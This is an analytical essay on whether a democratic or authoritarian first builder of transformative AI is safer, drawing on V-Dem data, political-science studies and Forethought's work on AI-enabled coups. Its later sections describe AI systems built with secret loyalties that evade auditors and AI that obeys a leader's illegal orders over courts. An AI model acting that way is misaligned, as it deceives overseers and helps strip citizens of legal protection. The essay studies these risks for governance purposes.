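# Whether liberal democracy makes the first builder of transformative AI safer than authoritarian rule

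## The question and the terms of the comparison

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes economic, military and political life at least as much as the industrial revolution did. No existing system has had effects that large, but companies in the United States and China are trying to build one that would. Researchers, company heads and officials disagree about whether the world would be safer if the first such system were built under a liberal democracy rather than an authoritarian government.

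Many people treat the answer as obvious. In April 2025 Tomás B. asked on the forum LessWrong, in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, whether anyone had written down a justification for that assumption. (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, USG is the US government, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) He assumed for the sake of argument that the AI would serve the national interest of whichever great power built it. As a citizen of neither country, he wanted to know what life would be like for a non-citizen under each. He added that if the intelligence of the governing class mattered at all, the CCP seemed to him far ahead.

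Much of the disagreement in the post's 87 comments comes from people using "worse" in different senses and comparing different things, so the terms need care.

### Terms

"Transformative" describes what AI does to the world. Some writers instead define the technology by its abilities. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026 he thought such AI might be one or two years away, or considerably further. AI with those abilities would very likely be transformative, though a society could in principle adopt it slowly.

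A developer is the company or state project that trains the most capable AI systems. The first builder is the first developer to have transformative AI, together with the government that has authority over it. Including both matters because an American company and the US government can want different things, as can a Chinese company and the CCP. The first builder's chain of command consists of the people who can order a system trained, used or stopped, and the people who can refuse or overrule them.

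A liberal democracy is a state with competitive elections, independent courts and individual rights that bind the government. In an authoritarian state, voters cannot remove the government in free elections, and independent courts cannot overrule it. Many states fit neither description well. Some, for instance, hold fair elections while their courts and legislatures are losing the power to constrain the executive. The United States is now one of these states on the measure that political scientists use most often in this debate.

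### How V-Dem classes the United States and China

V-Dem, short for Varieties of Democracy, is a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Every year it asks experts on each country to rate features of its politics, such as how hard the government tries to censor the media or whether the legislature investigates wrongdoing by the executive in practice. Typically five or more experts rate each feature. V-Dem then combines the ratings into indices that run from 0 to 1.

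The relevant index is the Liberal Democracy Index. Half of it covers whether elections are free and fair, whether everyone can vote, and whether parties and media can operate. The other half covers limits on the executive between elections, namely checks by the legislature and courts, the rule of law, and equal civil liberties.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) also sorts countries into four classes. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for its executive. An electoral autocracy has them, but they are not sufficiently free and fair, or the freedoms surrounding them are too weak. An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections and adequately protects those freedoms. A liberal democracy meets the same standards and also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties, and equality before the law.

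| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Class, end of 2025 | Electoral democracy | Closed autocracy |
| Liberal Democracy Index, 2025 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Rank among 179 countries | 51 | 171 |

The American figure was 0.75 a year earlier. V-Dem has 25,464 yearly country scores going back to 1789, and only 36 of them show a larger one-year fall. The Pew Research Center notes that the score is the lowest for the United States since 1965. The fall cost the country a label it had held for over fifty years, so if one takes the categories literally, the country with the strongest AI industry is no longer a liberal democracy at all. (Nor are Britain and Canada, which sit in the same class.)

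Relying on the label would be a mistake, though. In a commentary in the same volume, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the breakpoints between classes arbitrary and say that two countries in the same class may differ much more than two in neighbouring classes. Nord and colleagues mark the United States as possibly belonging in the higher class. The score is also uncertain. V-Dem's low and high estimates for 2025 are 0.51 and 0.62, both well below the 2024 figure.

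*US downgraded in democracy index as press freedom concerns grow* (Stelter, 2026) reports that right-wing critics deride V-Dem as "Soros-funded" because George Soros's foundation is one of its many funders. That complaint doesn't concern V-Dem's method. A better objection is that experts on one country may share a mood, so asking five of them instead of one won't cancel the error. Even so, the shared mood would have to be very strong to explain the gap between scores of 0.57 and 0.04. Stelter also notes that the United States still ranks far above most countries for freedom of expression.

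For this question, the change of class matters less than which indicators fell. The largest drops were in constraints on the executive, the rule of law, individual liberties and freedom of expression. The electoral indicators hardly moved, partly because V-Dem rates elections only in election years and carried the 2024 ratings forward. The argument that democracy makes the first builder safer relies heavily on courts, legislatures and a free press to restrain the builder, and V-Dem's experts think these parts of the American system weakened in 2025.

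### Four meanings of "safer"

People who ask which country would be safer may have any of these in mind:

- Less loss of control. Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems pursue goals their builders did not intend and nobody can correct them.
- Less seizure of power at home, where a few people use AI to take or keep political power illegitimately. Under an authoritarian government the "keep" is the main worry, since the taking has already happened.
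- Less harm to other countries, by conquest, coercion or neglect. This is what Tomás B. was asking about when he wrote as a non-citizen of both powers.
- Less lock-in, meaning a state of affairs, such as one group's rule, that becomes very hard ever to reverse.

A political system can do well on one of these and badly on another. On loss of control, MattJ, a commenter on Tomás B.'s post, suggested that autocrats might restrict AI more tightly than elected leaders would, because they fear any rival and a superintelligent system could be a formidable one. If that is right, the fear of rivals that makes an authoritarian builder worse for its citizens' liberty could also make it safer in this one respect. Another commenter, GeneSmith, answered that the Soviet Union ran large risks with its biological weapons programme during the Cold War. Both points are plausible, but neither concerns how the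 regime would then treat its own people.

A country with powerful AI could also harm its own people without harming other countries, or the reverse. Amodei describes a world in which several powers each have powerful AI and none can overpower the others. None could conquer another, but each government could still repress its own population, which would find it very hard to overthrow the government without powerful AI of its own. In the opposite case, a country keeps its liberties at home and imposes itself on everyone else. A commenter called Ben feared something like this from the United States. He much preferred what America claims to stand for, but he thought Americans regard their values as universal truths, whereas a Chinese AI might be content to leave foreigners to their own ways. On that reasoning, the country with the more attractive values carries the greater risk of world domination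 by a single power. This is a guess about national character, and it would have to account for China's conduct toward its neighbours, but the distinction between harm at home and harm abroad is sound.

Lock-in can happen without a seizure of power. Tenoke, another participant, described an imagined 2035 in which the public helped to write the values of a widely used AI and could in theory vote to change them, but in practice the AI ran everything and the values were more or less fixed. A seizure of power also doesn't guarantee lock-in, because a dictatorship that AI has made stronger might still fall in the next succession crisis.

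The essay *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* treats human flourishing, misalignment (AI with the wrong goals) and war as separate questions. How to combine the answers depends on one's values, so two readers who agree on every prediction about a CCP-led future could still disagree about how bad it would be. The essay takes a fairly utilitarian perspective, which counts welfare and values democracy only for its effects. From that perspective, some common reasons for disliking the CCP look less decisive over the long term, but the essay concedes that a CCP-led future looks considerably worse if one places intrinsic value on democracy, diversity or human rights.

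### Three comparisons

Comparing democracy with autocracy can mean comparing averages over many countries, the United States and China today, or two particular developers. People often cite evidence about one of these comparisons to support a claim about another.

Comparisons of the average democracy with the average autocracy have the most data behind them, with more than two centuries of country scores, and they show that democracies repress their citizens less on average. But autocracies vary widely. Nord and colleagues count 92, including Singapore at 0.36 on the Liberal Democracy Index, India at 0.26 and Eritrea at 0.01. What is true of the typical autocracy may not be true of China, which scores near the bottom of the group. All of the data also come from states run by people, including soldiers, clerks and policemen who could delay carrying out orders.

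Comparing the United States with China as they are now avoids the problem of averages, but the comparison can quickly go out of date. V-Dem's latest scores describe 31 December 2025. The American score moved by 0.18 in the year before that, about a third of the remaining gap with China's. In the comments on Tomás B.'s post, Mis-Understandings defended the preference for an American AI partly on the ground that people expect Washington to treat the members of its bloc better than Beijing treats its own. Thane Ruthenis answered that this might have been true of earlier administrations but was "completely false" for the current one. Another commenter, Afterimage, had similar doubts but thought the best argument for America was that its president would be gone in under four years. That is an argument about the political system, and it works only if transformative AI arrives late enough for a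 change of president to matter, or if the president in office when it arrives still has to leave.

On the developers themselves, a commenter named robo argued that there is more variance within countries than between them. The disruptive newcomer that cared most about free software came from China, which robo attributed to chance, since China isn't the more libertarian country. robo also raised the main objection, which is that individual differences tend to average out in a large group such as a bureaucracy. A hundred random Americans drafting a constitution for an AI would therefore probably give more weight to political self-determination, and less to political unity, than a hundred random Chinese people. David J Higgs replied that no developer is a random sample of its country, and he doubted that a hundred Google employees would answer much like a hundred ordinary Americans.

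Higgs has the stronger argument. Hiring, promotion and politics all select the people in a chain of command, and a handful of them may make the important decisions. But the country still matters, because a government can pass laws for a developer, watch it, or take it over. The first builder will be a single developer under a single government. Averages over many countries give a starting guess about how that pair will behave. We should adjust the guess for the country's present condition, then adjust it further for what we know about the actual people and rules.

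### Who is ahead

American developers lead in AI, and in January 2026 Amodei ranked China second in capabilities and judged it the country most likely to overtake the United States. He did not estimate how many months Chinese models were behind, but he said China was several years behind in its ability to produce frontier chips in quantity. A gap in chip-making need not produce an equal gap in models, because developers can also train on chips that someone else made. Amodei therefore wants the United States to stop selling such chips to China.

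The most likely first builder, then, is an American company under the authority of the US government. China could overtake it, or could build transformative AI soon afterwards. In the second case, the first builder's political system would matter mainly because it would affect how that builder used its head start. Amodei fears that a head start could grow, since each generation of AI can help to design and train the next. If he is right, even a small lead might become a decisive lead, one large enough to let its holder overpower every rival.

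### The main positions

The best-known statement of the national-security view is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He expected superintelligence to transform military power and concluded that America, not a dictator, must control the core infrastructure for building it. Anthropic takes a related position. It wants democratically elected governments to be responsible for the rules and norms that shape AI, and it counts the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party taking the lead in AI among the greatest threats to a good transition to transformative AI.

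Amodei's own essay contains something more discriminating, an order of concern about who might use AI to seize power:

1. The CCP, because China combines strength in AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI. They normally have safeguards against turning the army and intelligence services on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get round them, and in some democracies the safeguards are already eroding.
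3. Non-democratic countries with large datacenters. They mostly can't build frontier models, but they could seize the machines on their soil and run such models for their own ends.
4. AI companies, which have the datacenters, the models, the expertise and a daily line to millions of users, and lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

The list places democracies with strong AI above autocracies without it, so the ranking depends largely on access to the technology, not on type of government alone. It also covers only the seizure of power, at home or over other countries. Amodei discusses loss of control in a separate part of the essay, and the order for that risk may differ. He heads an AI company and puts AI companies last. He admits that he finds the subject awkward, and says the governance of such companies deserves a lot of scrutiny.

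Others think the country matters little, though some of their reasons conflict. Vladimir Nesov, in the discussion of Tomás B.'s question, expected roughly the same spread of outcomes whoever starts the process, because the science of controlling AI is so poor and nobody is willing to wait for it to improve. Mitchell Porter argued that neither the Federalist Papers nor the Communist Manifesto helps us understand agents with godlike power, so one can't infer from a political system what a superintelligence developed under it would be like. A commenter called sanyer accepted that people might keep control of a superintelligence, but saw a danger in that, because whichever group held it would have such an advantage over everyone else in the country that checks and balances would stop working. Michael Dickens said he didn't expect an AGI to respect democracy under either Donald Trump or Sam Altman,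 the head of OpenAI.

Nesov's objection is much weaker if some developers are much more careful than others, partly because of their governments. The worry about a small group taking over depends on whether anyone could notice and stop that group before its advantage became overwhelming. On that point, Erich Grunewald gave Tomás B. the most concrete answer. He expected AI development under the CCP to be less transparent, so the world would be less likely to hear about reckless decisions or early accidents. In the United States, he argued, voters, courts, the press and a large field of nonprofits could improve regulation, push a government project toward responsible choices, and perhaps stop someone who tried to use an early AGI to concentrate power.

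## How elections, courts and rights limit rulers

Erich Grunewald hopes that American voters, courts and journalists might stop someone from using an early AGI to concentrate power. His hope draws on a much older argument for constitutional government. Any ruler may want to abuse power, so the argument relies on obstacles that make abuse harder, and it holds even if democracies don't choose better people.

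### From an order to its defeat

Suppose a president wants to cripple the opposition party by ordering the tax agency to audit its donors on invented grounds. The argument for democracy then goes step by step:

1. The president wants the audits and gives the order. If he expects to fail and to pay for the attempt, he may never give it, so the later steps can work without anyone seeing them work.
2. Somebody outside his circle notices. This takes written orders or other traces, insiders who can talk without losing their livelihoods, and newspapers that can print what they learn.
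3. An official lawfully refuses. The law has to place the official's duty above the president's command and protect the official's job. The president also has to need this particular official. If ten colleagues will do the work instead, the refusal only delays it.
4. A court or the legislature overrules the president. A court needs someone entitled to sue, judges whom the president can't dismiss, and enough time to rule before the damage is done. A legislature needs members whose careers don't depend on the president, and it needs a threat, such as cutting his budget or removing him.
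5. Voters remove him. There has to be an election soon enough to matter, an honest count, a rival who is free to campaign, enough voters who object to the audits, and a president who leaves after losing.

Officials' refusal, a court ruling or an election could each stop the audits. If each worked half the time and they failed independently, only one abuse in eight would get past all three. In practice they often fail together, because all three depend on officials. A court has no soldiers, so its ruling binds the president only if officials carry it out. An election removes him only if officials count the votes honestly and then take orders from the winner. If the same officials are responsible for all three and are loyal to the president, the figure could be much closer to one in two.

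Authoritarian rulers face obstacles too. Their officials stall, their colleagues object, and their generals sometimes overthrow them. But no independent court protects an official who refuses an order, and only a few people can remove the ruler.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

Selectorate theory explains why it matters when a ruler depends on only a few supporters. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out at length in their 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival*. The theory assumes that leaders want to stay in office, whatever else they want.

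The theory uses the sizes of two groups. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues define the selectorate (S) as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy with universal suffrage, the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition is roughly as many voters as it takes to win. In a military dictatorship, the winning coalition may be a few dozen officers.

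Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare simplify the theory to a leader's choice between spending a fixed budget on a public good, which benefits everyone, and spending it on private rewards for supporters. Suppose the budget is 100, and spending it all on a public good, such as clean water or honest courts, is worth 1 to each person in the country.

- With 10 supporters, private rewards come to 10 each. The supporters prefer that to a public good worth 1, so the leader pays them off.
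- With 1,000 supporters, private rewards come to 0.1 each. The supporters now prefer the public good, so the leader provides it.

The leader's best choice changes from private rewards to the public good at 100 supporters, where each option is worth 1 to a supporter. In general, a budget B split among W supporters gives each of them B/W, so a public good worth g to each person is worth more to them once W is larger than B/g. If the country has 10,000 inhabitants, the public good is worth 10,000 in total and the private rewards only 100. The leader with ten supporters still chooses the private rewards, though he may be no greedier than the leader with a thousand.

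The size of the selectorate affects how loyal a ruler's supporters are. *Selectorate theory*, a page on the AI research site Alignment Forum, lists five rules for rulers from a later book by members of the same group. One rule is to have a large nominal selectorate, because it supplies replacements for anyone who dissents. Suppose a challenger will also need ten supporters and could draw them from any of the 10,000 inhabitants. A supporter who helps him into office has about one chance in a thousand of a place in the new coalition, so the expected reward for deserting is 10 × 0.001, or 0.01. The present ruler can therefore pay his supporters much less than 10 and keep the difference without losing their support. This helps to explain why a dictator might hold elections in which everyone votes but the votes have no effect.

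In a democracy, the winning coalition may be about half the selectorate. A voter who deserts the leader then has an even chance of joining the winning side, and gets the public goods either way. So leaders have to keep performing, and many still lose. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and Siverson argue that leaders find it harder to stay in office in the mostly democratic systems where good policy is also good politics.

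The model leaves out a lot, including that some rulers would rather lose office than give up a cause. Real winning coalitions are also hard to count, particularly in one-party states. But the model gives a reason to expect better treatment from elected leaders without assuming that they are better people. It also implies that this protection depends on rulers continuing to need many supporters, and transformative AI might reduce that need.

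### Promises that bind

A ruler who needs many supporters has a reason to promise them decent treatment. The supporters also need a reason to believe he will keep that promise after he gets what he wants from them.

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied this problem through loans to the English Crown. A king who borrows promises to repay with interest, but once he has the money he would gain by keeping it, and lenders know this. His reputation gives them some protection, because a king who defaults will struggle to borrow again. North and Weingast argue that this protection fails in two cases. The first is when a king finds another source of money and no longer needs his old lenders. For example, Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale. The second is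 when a king is fighting a war for his survival. He then cares little about his credit ten years later, so he defaults when the lenders have most at stake.

The seventeenth-century Stuart kings used threats to get many of their loans. In 1604–05 the Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for one year, and in December 1609 it still owed £20,363. The Glorious Revolution of 1688 gave Parliament a central role in government, made judges independent of the Crown, and required the king to get Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan. Between 1688 and 1697 government borrowing grew more than tenfold. North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to trust the government because it could no longer easily break its word. On this view, limiting a ruler's power can also strengthen him, because people will lend, invest and make bargains that they would otherwise refuse.

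Economic historians dispute how much of this the constitution explains. Sussman and Yafeh, in *Constitutions and Commitment: Evidence on the Relation between Institutions and the Cost of Capital*, found that the risk premium on British government debt, the extra interest lenders demand to cover the risk of default, stayed high after 1688 and even rose in the following decades. Interest rates also moved considerably with wars and political instability during much of the eighteenth century. Other critics say the important reforms came gradually, before the Revolution. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, responds that 1688 was a real break, but he credits different reforms than North and Weingast did.

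Lenders trusted the English government more than before, since they lent it ten times as much at a similar rate. But they still charged a high premium, evidently because they feared default when war or political crisis came. The English case therefore supports the modest claim that constraints made the government's promises more credible, though still risky.

A government with transformative AI would find it hard to make a credible promise never to use it against domestic critics. It would be most tempted to break that promise during a war or when the ruler was about to lose office. North and Weingast say that a constitution has to be self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties must still have an incentive to respect the bargain after making it. England's Parliament had that incentive because it represented people with wealth to protect. A law limiting the use of AI would help only if the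 people who had to enforce it also stood to lose if it were broken.

### What the data on repression show

If these arguments are right, democratic governments should kill, torture and imprison fewer of their own people. Most statistical studies find this pattern, but repression doesn't fall steadily as democracy increases.

Davenport and Armstrong (2004), in *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights*, examined the years 1976 to 1996 with methods that don't assume a straight-line relationship between democracy and repression. One of these was LOESS, which fits the data a stretch at a time and can therefore reveal a curve or a step. They measured democracy on the Polity scale, which rates political institutions and has a top score of 10. More democracy brought no clear reduction in repression below a score of about 8, but repression fell above that level.

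*Does Democracy Constrain Rulers or Pacify Dissidents?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2015) reports that a second team, including Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, also found that democracy reduces state coercion only above a fairly high level. That team used records from much the same period as the first, so its finding is only partly independent support.

The steps described above may depend on one another, which would explain a threshold. An elected legislature achieves little if the police ignore it, and independent judges achieve little if nobody dares to bring them a case. A country that acquires only one of these institutions may therefore see no benefit.

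A country may even become more repressive for a while as it democratizes. In *The Promise of Democratic Pacification*, Davenport examined killing separately from political restrictions, such as bans and censorship, in 137 countries over the same two decades. Established democracy generally reduced both, but democratization tended to increase them, especially the restrictions.

These results are stronger evidence about mature democracies than about partial or unstable ones. V-Dem's score of 0.57 for the United States isn't on the Polity scale, so we can't use it to determine which side of the threshold the country is on. But if there is a threshold, a country near it could lose much of its protection through a modest decline, while the same decline in a dictatorship would change little.

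To assess democracy's apparent effect on repression, Hill and Jones (2014), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Explanations for State Repression*, tested whether knowing about a country's institutions helps to predict how repressive its government is. Researchers usually test whether an association is statistically significant, meaning that it would be unlikely to arise by chance, but with thousands of yearly country records, even a trivial association can pass that test.

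They did this in two ways, which Political Violence at Glance's *Predicting Government Violence to Improve Theory and Practice* (2014) explains in plain language. First, they started with a model containing only income per head and population, added other suspected causes, and checked whether the predictions improved. They checked this with cross-validation, which means fitting a model on part of the data and testing it on the rest. Second, they used random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees and makes fewer assumptions about how the causes interact.

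Few of the suspected causes of repression substantially improved predictions of it, but some features of countries' legal systems did very well, as did some economic and demographic factors. Democratic institutions, the most studied cause, predicted certain kinds of repression much better than others, which Hill and Jones attribute to an overlap in definitions. Because a government that jails opposition candidates gets a worse democracy rating for doing so, using the rating to predict political imprisonment is partly circular.

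V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index also counts civil liberties as part of democracy, so a correlation between the index and respect for liberties is weak evidence that elections or courts cause that respect. The index is still useful for describing a country. The good results for legal systems support the argument for democracy better, because courts are supposed to provide much of the restraint on rulers. These results also suggest that someone assessing a first builder should give more weight to its country's courts than to its overall rating.

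Even the associations that survive this test may not be causal. Rich, peaceful countries are more likely to be stable democracies, and their governments have less reason to repress people. Researchers can adjust for income and population, but not for every difference between countries such as Denmark and Eritrea. Causation may also run in the other direction, since a government facing an armed rebellion may suspend elections as well as kill people.

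The title of the 2015 essay from Political Violence at a Glance also raises the possibility that democracy may reduce repression by pacifying dissidents, who can vote and protest and so have less reason to take up arms. A government that faces no serious challenge has little to repress. If this explains most of the effect, the good record of democracies is weaker evidence than it seems of what would happen if a democratic leader wanted to abuse power. This matters a great deal for AI, because the fear is that a leader will use it to try to seize control, and the argument for democracy depends on institutions that can stop him.

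### What happens when a leader dies

A better test would change the ruler and keep the political system the same. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken came close to this by studying leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents. Leaders usually fall from power for reasons connected with the state of the country, which makes it hard to separate their effect from everything else, but the timing of these deaths is more or less random.

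Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these leaders, 77 died in office from illness or accident, and 57 of the deaths were usable. For each of the 57, they compared economic growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

Growth varies a lot anyway, so they had to work out how much change to expect by chance. If leaders made no difference, the change between two five-year averages would have a variance of 2σ²/5, where σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth around its usual level. They divided each squared change by that variance and averaged the results to get a number, J. A J of 1 means that growth changed no more than it ordinarily would. A larger J means that leaders matter. If successive leaders' abilities are unrelated, then a leader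 one standard deviation better than average raises growth by

θ = σ√((J − 1)/5).

Across all 57 deaths, J was 1.31. With σ at about 6 percentage points, this gives a very large effect of about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. When Jones and Olken repeated the test with dates five or six years before the deaths, the effect disappeared, as it should if the deaths caused it.

They then sorted the leaders by their countries' Polity scores:

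| | Autocrats | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 29 | 22 |
| J | 1.62 | 1.00 |
| Estimated effect on yearly growth | 2.1 points | None detectable |

Among autocrats, the effect was strongest for those with the fewest institutions around them. Jones and Olken found a clear effect in the nine cases without political parties and none in the fifteen cases with parties. They found a similar difference between autocracies without a legislature and those with one.

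On average, growth neither rose nor fell when a leader died, as some countries had lost a good leader and others a disastrous one. Mozambique's economy shrank by an average of 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. Jones and Olken point out that democratic institutions might have prevented Machel's policies but might also have held back the successful ones of Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore and Deng Xiaoping in China. Constraints on rulers narrow the gap between the results of the best and the worst. That is a good trade if the worst outcomes are permanent, because later good rulers can repair a bad decade of growth but can't undo lock-in.

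This is the best-designed of the studies here, but it includes only twenty-two democratic leaders, so it could have missed a modest effect among them. Finding a clear effect in one group and an unclear one in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. Democracies also choose their leaders differently and remove bad ones more easily, and Jones and Olken acknowledge that they can't fully separate these features from limits on a leader's power. Economic growth is also a very different outcome from repression or the control of AI. Jones and Olken found no unusual changes in war or civil war after leaders died, but such conflicts are rare, and the sample may have been too small to detect a change.

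Individual rulers can also affect the political system. Jones and Olken later studied attempts to assassinate leaders between 1875 and 2004 and found that, on average, successful assassinations of autocrats led to lasting moves toward democracy (Kellogg School of Management, 2008). In some autocracies, then, the survival of the system depended on who was in charge.

These findings suggest that who is in command matters most where the political system constrains that person least, which counts against treating the political system and the chain of command as rival explanations. Even if the character of the person in charge decides how a first builder behaves, it still matters whether the builder's country has courts and a legislature that can overrule that person.

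The findings also complicate predictions about China, which has a ruling party and a legislature. The party did not prevent the forced collectivisation of farming or the Cultural Revolution under Mao Zedong, although the fifteen autocracies with parties might suggest that such bodies restrain a ruler. In one of the paper's starkest examples, China's growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent after his death in 1976. The party can restrain a leader's AI project only if someone in it is able to refuse the leader, and that can change from one leader to the next.

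### People the majority leaves out

The constraints described so far mainly protect people whose support a ruler needs. Suppose the leader with 1,000 supporters in the worked example governs a country of 1,500 people. If he seizes 2 units from each of the 500 people outside his coalition, he has another 1,000 to hand out, or 1 for each supporter. That doubles what they were getting from the public good. An election won't stop him, and he may well win votes for doing it.

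Rights and courts are supposed to prevent such bargains, but in the United States slavery lasted more than seventy years under a constitution with elections, an independent Supreme Court and a bill of rights. In 1860 nearly four million people were enslaved. They had no vote, and the law treated them as property, so the constitution's protection of property favored their owners. Similarly, the Parliament that North and Weingast describe protected the wealthy, whom it represented.

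During the Second World War, the American government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them citizens, from their homes on the West Coast and held them in camps. The government did this openly, but publicity did little to help the internees because most of the people with the power to object agreed with the policy or didn't care. Few officials refused to take part, Congress supported the policy, and in 1944 voters re-elected Franklin Roosevelt, the president who had authorised it. That December, the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion from the coast, though on the same day it ruled that the government couldn't go on detaining a citizen it conceded was loyal.

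Authoritarian rule is no safer for minorities. They have often suffered far worse under dictatorships than Japanese Americans did when the United States interned them during the Second World War, and they had no court to go to and no free press to argue for them. Congress apologised for the internment in 1988 and paid compensation to survivors. This took more than forty years, and it was possible because the government had changed hands many times and a later one was free to reject the policy. A democratic first builder would offer similar protection to excluded groups and to foreigners without a vote, since later voters and judges might take their side. That protection would work only if those voters and judges still had the power to reverse what the builder did.

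## How advanced AI could weaken those limits

Courts and elections restrain a president only if officials obey judges and the election winner. Dictators also depend on people, including soldiers who will fire on a crowd, clerks who will keep the files and workers who will turn up. Amodei thinks this dependence limits repression in today's autocracies, because there is often a limit to how cruel people will be on command. An autocracy that used AI for this work would not face that limit.

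The most detailed account of how AI could free rulers from depending on other people, in democracies as well as autocracies, is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills that matter for taking power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. It also assumes that this AI can run robots good enough to replace soldiers. AI in April 2025 was far from this capable, and the argument depends on somebody building such a system.

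### How many people have to say yes

Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 100 officials, and each has a 2 percent chance of refusing or calling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 go along is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If AI replaces 95 of them, the chance that the remaining five go along is 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent. These figures are invented, and real officials influence one another, but the example shows why Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people will have their "fingers on the button".

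AI systems could, in principle, refuse some orders themselves. But a government would probably run thousands of copies of one model, and those copies will mostly respond alike to the same order in the same circumstances. A thousand copies would therefore give about as much protection as one official. That protection might still be good if the model refuses reliably, which depends on how one developer trained it.

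The fewer people a leader needs, the smaller his winning coalition. The leader in the earlier example had a budget of 100 and needed 1,000 supporters, so he provided a public good worth 1 to each of them. If AI replaces 980 of them, he can pay each of the remaining 20 supporters 5. They prefer that to the public good, so he drops it. If AI later replaces those 20 as well, he doesn't need to share anything. Forethought similarly argues that a successful coup leader could use AI to replace even his closest allies.

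In a democracy, most of the winning coalition are voters, whom AI can't replace. A president formally needs the votes of roughly half the electorate, but he depends on them only if losing an election would actually remove him. That depends on how many people would have to help him ignore the result. In a mature democracy he would need a great many soldiers, police officers and civil servants, and he couldn't count on them. AI could reduce that number to a handful without any change to election law, so the country might look as democratic as before until a president lost and refused to leave.

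Rulers also need people for their taxes. Forethought compares a government funded by AI to one funded by oil. Governments with oil often become less accountable because they don't depend on their citizens' prosperity. North and Weingast described something similar in English kings who found a new source of money and no longer needed their old lenders. Norway is an exception, perhaps because it was already a strong democracy when it found oil. If that is the reason, a country with strong institutions may cope better with AI revenue than one that gets the revenue before it has built them.

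### Three risk factors

Forethought identifies three things that would make a coup easier. One is singular loyalty, which means that AI systems are openly built to obey one person or a small group. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, since many people will press for government and military AI to follow the law. But heads of state have the authority to push for systems that obey them, and they could want such systems even if they aren't planning a coup.

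In Forethought's military example, a country buys robot soldiers in a hurry because of tension with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey him. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. Even if everyone involved meant well, haste and vague drafting have left the country with an army that could stage a coup.

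An AI system has a secret loyalty if it covertly serves one person or group while appearing to serve others. Opponents can at least object to an openly loyal system. If the loyalty is secret, a legislature could approve impeccable published rules and still have put its army under somebody else's control. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is a senior executive at a leading developer, though it could also be an official or a foreign government. It judges that, as of 2025, anyone who tried to build a secret loyalty into a prominent system would struggle to hide it from colleagues. It is unclear whether auditors will be able to detect secret loyalties as AI improves, especially if they have weaker AI than the developer or only partial access to its systems. Elections and courts offer little protection because voters and judges can't act against a loyalty nobody has discovered.

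Exclusive access, where a few people can use far more capable AI than anyone else, is dangerous even if the government and army have automated nothing. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, as AI speeds up AI research, and perhaps as governments merge projects for security. By April 2025 only three companies had ever topped the leaderboard of GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Security rules might also restrict a developer's strongest systems to a few executives or officials.

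In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, Davidson described how a head of state might use such access. A leader who wants to remove the checks on his power usually faces a long contest with the people defending them. If he has brilliant AI advisers and his opponents don't, his chances improve, but it is unclear by how much. Forethought acknowledges that AI's advantage over humans in persuasion and political strategy might turn out to be modest. Politicians with excellent advice also often lose.

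### A president automates the executive branch

Forethought illustrates singular loyalty in government with a scenario. A popular president announces that AI systems will take over work throughout the executive branch. He demands that they put his directives first and check only minimally whether an order is legal. The media protest and officials resign. The president replaces the staff with loyal systems anyway and pressures the courts into allowing it.

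The scenario stops there. As an example of what the change would do, suppose the president who wants the tax agency to audit the opposition's donors on invented grounds now gives the order to an automated agency.

1. He is more likely to give the order, because he expects the agency to obey.
2. No uneasy auditor calls a journalist. The system may keep a better record of the order than any human office would, but this helps only if someone outside the president's circle has the right to read it.
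3. No official refuses. The agency also no longer runs short of staff, so it can audit every donor instead of a few.
4. A donor sues and wins, and the judge orders the agency to stop. The system was trained to put the president's directives first, so it stops only if its rules make an exception for court orders.
5. Voters can still remove him. State and local officials run American elections, so automating the federal government wouldn't give him direct control of the count. But the opposition has to campaign with frightened donors.

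Officials who resign in protest normally deprive a government of people it needs, but these resignations would open up posts that the president wanted to give to AI.

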